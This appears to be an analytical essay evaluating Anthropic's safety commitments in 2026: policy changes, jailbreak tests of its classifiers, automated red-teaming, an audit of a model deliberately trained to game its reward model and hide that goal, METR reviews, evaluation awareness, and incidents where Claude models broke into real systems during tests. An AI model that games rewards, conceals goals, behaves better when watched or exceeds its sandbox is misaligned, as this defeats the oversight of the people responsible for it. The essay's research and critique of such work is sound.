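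The escape clause makes the change smaller, but not trivial. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals fell short, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and promises more only in certain conditions. It will delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that they are safe, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic falls behind their standard. Neither condition looks easy to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

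This mainly concerns Commitment IV, the promise about what a company will do when a model goes over a limit. A company weakens that promise if it reserves the right to proceed because its rivals are proceeding, however well it measures the risk. That alone does not break Commitment V, because the company can still improve its tests and safeguards.

Anthropic has since slowed down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued for slower AI development but described a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Commitment IV is meant to produce costly steps like these, but Anthropic chose them and can reverse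 them. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, which is investment under Commitment V.

Anthropic had another reason for dropping the pause, which does concern Commitment V. As GovAI reports it, the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would bring very expensive safeguards or even a halt. With a smaller penalty, the company should assess its models more honestly. The November 2026 declaration fits that argument. A comparable finding would have required at least ASL-4 security under version 2.2, whereas under version 3.4 it calls for security research, closer logging and better testing. But Anthropic made the declaration in a document for investors, where misleading statements can bring legal penalties, so the softer policy may have had little to do with it.

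## Did research and Risk Reports make the assessments more reliable?

Anthropic has the money to invest heavily in safety. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion, has $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. The figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing.

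These totals do not show how much goes to assessing or reducing risk. Anthropic once set a fixed share of its computing power, 1 percent, for elicitation, which is one part of that work, but it dropped that share in October 2024. One percent of today's commitments would be about $8 billion. The transfer of more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards is a more direct sign of effort, but it is hard to judge without knowing how large those teams were before.

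Amodei prefers to point to the business Anthropic loses because of safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list that included strict biological filters and the delayed release of a model called Mythos. Those costs are real, but they come mostly from using safeguards, and Commitment V is about improving them. Calvin had pointed to the large amount of computing power Anthropic uses to speed up AI research, which Amodei regarded as ordinary business. The ratio of that computing power to the amount used for safety would be better evidence about Commitment V than either man's examples.

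### Cheaper and stronger filters

Anthropic has published a detailed account of the drawbacks of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote out which kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. They had a language model generate examples of both, then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers as a model produces them.

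The researchers offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break an early version. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then built a more usable one and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. The filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

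Human attackers did better than the machine-written attacks. When Anthropic put a demonstration of the system online for a week in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that screens all traffic with a light check and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computation. The newer version needed a fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier that examined every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

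This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic has kept the part of Commitment V about effective mitigations, because the company measured the same kind of safeguard at two dates and published its drawbacks as well as its benefits. The evidence that the drawbacks shrank is firmer than the evidence that the safeguard grew stronger, since testers spent fewer hours on the newer version and a different group might have broken it.

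A good filter also has to be switched on in the right places. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. After finding it, Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The unnoticed gap is close to the kind of failure that V's duty to check is meant to prevent. Research on the filters could be sound and still not reveal such a gap.

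### The red-teaming goal

In its Roadmap, Anthropic set itself the goal of developing a method of attacking its own safeguards that would outdo the combined work of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. The method would probably use a lot of automation. In October 2026, Anthropic judged that it had met the goal, after running its own comparison of its automated system with that year's bounties.

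An automated attacker can be useful even if it is no better than the outsiders, because Anthropic can run it again after every change to a filter, while a bounty takes months and depends on who takes part. But an automated attacker can also find many versions of the same flaw, so a simple count would overstate its performance. A better measure is how many flaws the outsiders found that the automated attacker missed. Anthropic still needs the bounty if that number is not close to zero.

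### Looking for a hidden objective

Filters deal with people who misuse a model. A misaligned model is harder to test for, because it might behave well whenever it is tested. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) studied whether investigators could catch one.

The researchers deliberately gave a model a bad goal. Developers often train a model using a second model, called a reward model, to score its answers, and these scores have quirks. The researchers trained their model on documents describing 52 supposed quirks, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that it had only read about. Its goal had become to get high scores from the reward model, even where that made its answers worse for users, and it had also learned not to admit this.

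Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into pieces people can interpret.

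The experiment gave Anthropic a case where the right answer was known in advance, which ordinary alignment testing lacks. But it was only one case, and probably an easier one than a real model would present. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about the quirks the model exploited. A goal that arose by accident might not be traceable to such documents. Three successes in three attempts are also too few to reliably estimate how often a similar team would fail.

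In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic draws a cautious conclusion from evidence of this general kind. The company cites its experience with training processes designed to go wrong as one reason to think that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, but it claims only that this experience makes such misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

### METR's reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before the company had to produce Risk Reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic released it with one internal review and one by METR. Several more METR reviews followed in 2026. Together, these reviews are better evidence about Anthropic's assessments than any grade, because the reviewers examined the argument itself more than once.

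The first full Risk Report did badly when METR (2026) reviewed its section on automated research in May. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey about how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of that model or a weaker one causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey's sample was too small, its answer options too coarse and its framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

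METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended better surveys and measures that would give earlier warning.

By August Anthropic had at least one such measure. METR's figure of 1.97 came from what *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls a leading indicator in the private version of the report. The indicator improves on the survey, and it came just as Anthropic's best task-based tests stopped being useful because the models had become too good at them.

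The public benefited less. The published report put the acceleration below two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but called a true figure above two plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for a conclusion that METR held with considerable uncertainty.

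### The October review of misalignment

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It supports the "low" estimate with eight claims. The main ones are that its models probably cannot do much in secret, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the company were wrong.

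Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

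The reason for the agreement matters because limited capability is not a mitigation, and Anthropic spends most of its effort on making its models more capable. If limited capability keeps the risk low, each stronger model makes the conclusion less secure, even if the safeguards don't change. Anthropic has released stronger models since the August report's cut-off in July.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. This is the most serious criticism for Commitment V, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer is 80 percent sure that the risk is low, and Anthropic's method gives a "low" result 90 percent of the time when the risk is low. If the method also gave a "low" result 60 percent of the time when the risk was high, that result should raise the observer's confidence only to about 86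 percent. If it made that mistake only 10 percent of the time, the observer's confidence should rise to about 97 percent. The reliability of an assessment therefore depends heavily on how the method would perform if the risk were high.

One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic lists the problem among the limitations of its August argument, and it could undermine several of the company's reasons at once. Anthropic relies on alignment tests of its current models and on its experience with earlier ones, but if models behave better when tested, both kinds of evidence will look too good. The company also included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning but is a poor check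 on whether Claude models can be trusted.

The October review provides limited evidence because it was fairly light and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They had less information than the team that failed in the auditing experiment, since that team could question the model. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

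### Errors that came to light

Sharing evidence with outsiders has already exposed one mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

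Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The response was thorough, but the company had assessed the risks of Opus 4.6 in February without knowing about an incident from the month before. It also later walked back its first explanation, given in a letter to Congress, that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals.

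In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming errors in August that it could have kept quiet. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and at one point had left agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading. This last error can make the assessments less reliable, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, which leaves Anthropic's monitors with less useful evidence. Publishing such errors helps other developers avoid them, as V asks, but some of them are reasons to trust the August assessment less.

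### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 a post on LessWrong accused Anthropic of breaking its own rule on publishing risk discussions. Smith summarises the argument in *Anthropic May Have Violated Its Own RSP by Not Publishing Mythos Risk*. Version 3.0 of the RSP says that when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

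Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and published a risk discussion that day, but its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had already been using the model for several weeks. The complaint that the discussion came late depends on what "publicly deploy" means. The post argued that if giving the model to about 40 more organisations in April was a public deployment, giving it to some of the world's largest companies in March must have been one too. Anthropic could answer that neither release was public and that it published the discussion voluntarily. A separate rule gives the company 30 days to publish after it decides that an internal model poses significant extra risk, but the post considered a breach of that rule less clear.

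The accusation is plausible but minor. Even the person who made it thought the delay mattered little for catastrophic risk, and worried more about "an organizational inability to create and follow a checklist". The ambiguity is a bigger problem because the most capable models now often go to selected partners first, which is when an early risk discussion would be most useful.

### Standards and outside evaluation

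The duty to share and learn is the easiest of Commitment V's three duties for Anthropic to document. Anthropic contributes to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and has responded to the institute's request for information on the security of AI agents. It helped found the Frontier Model Forum, where developers share safety research, and CoSAI, a coalition on AI security. It also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate shows that Anthropic takes an outside standard into account, but a company with a well-run management system can still misjudge its models.

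Anthropic also lists the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software, which it created in 2024 and later donated to a foundation. The protocol contributes to technical standards but has little to do with the science of assessing severe risks.

Its work with outside evaluators is more relevant and has changed quickly. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that the company has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. That removes one of the main weaknesses of the October misalignment review, whose terms were set before the arrangement. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, as it did in November,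 but METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so and whether METR's findings depend on the missing information.

Other developers have also accepted outside evaluation, though not yet on these terms. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape control. Anthropic can claim credit for taking part but not for the method, which METR designed.
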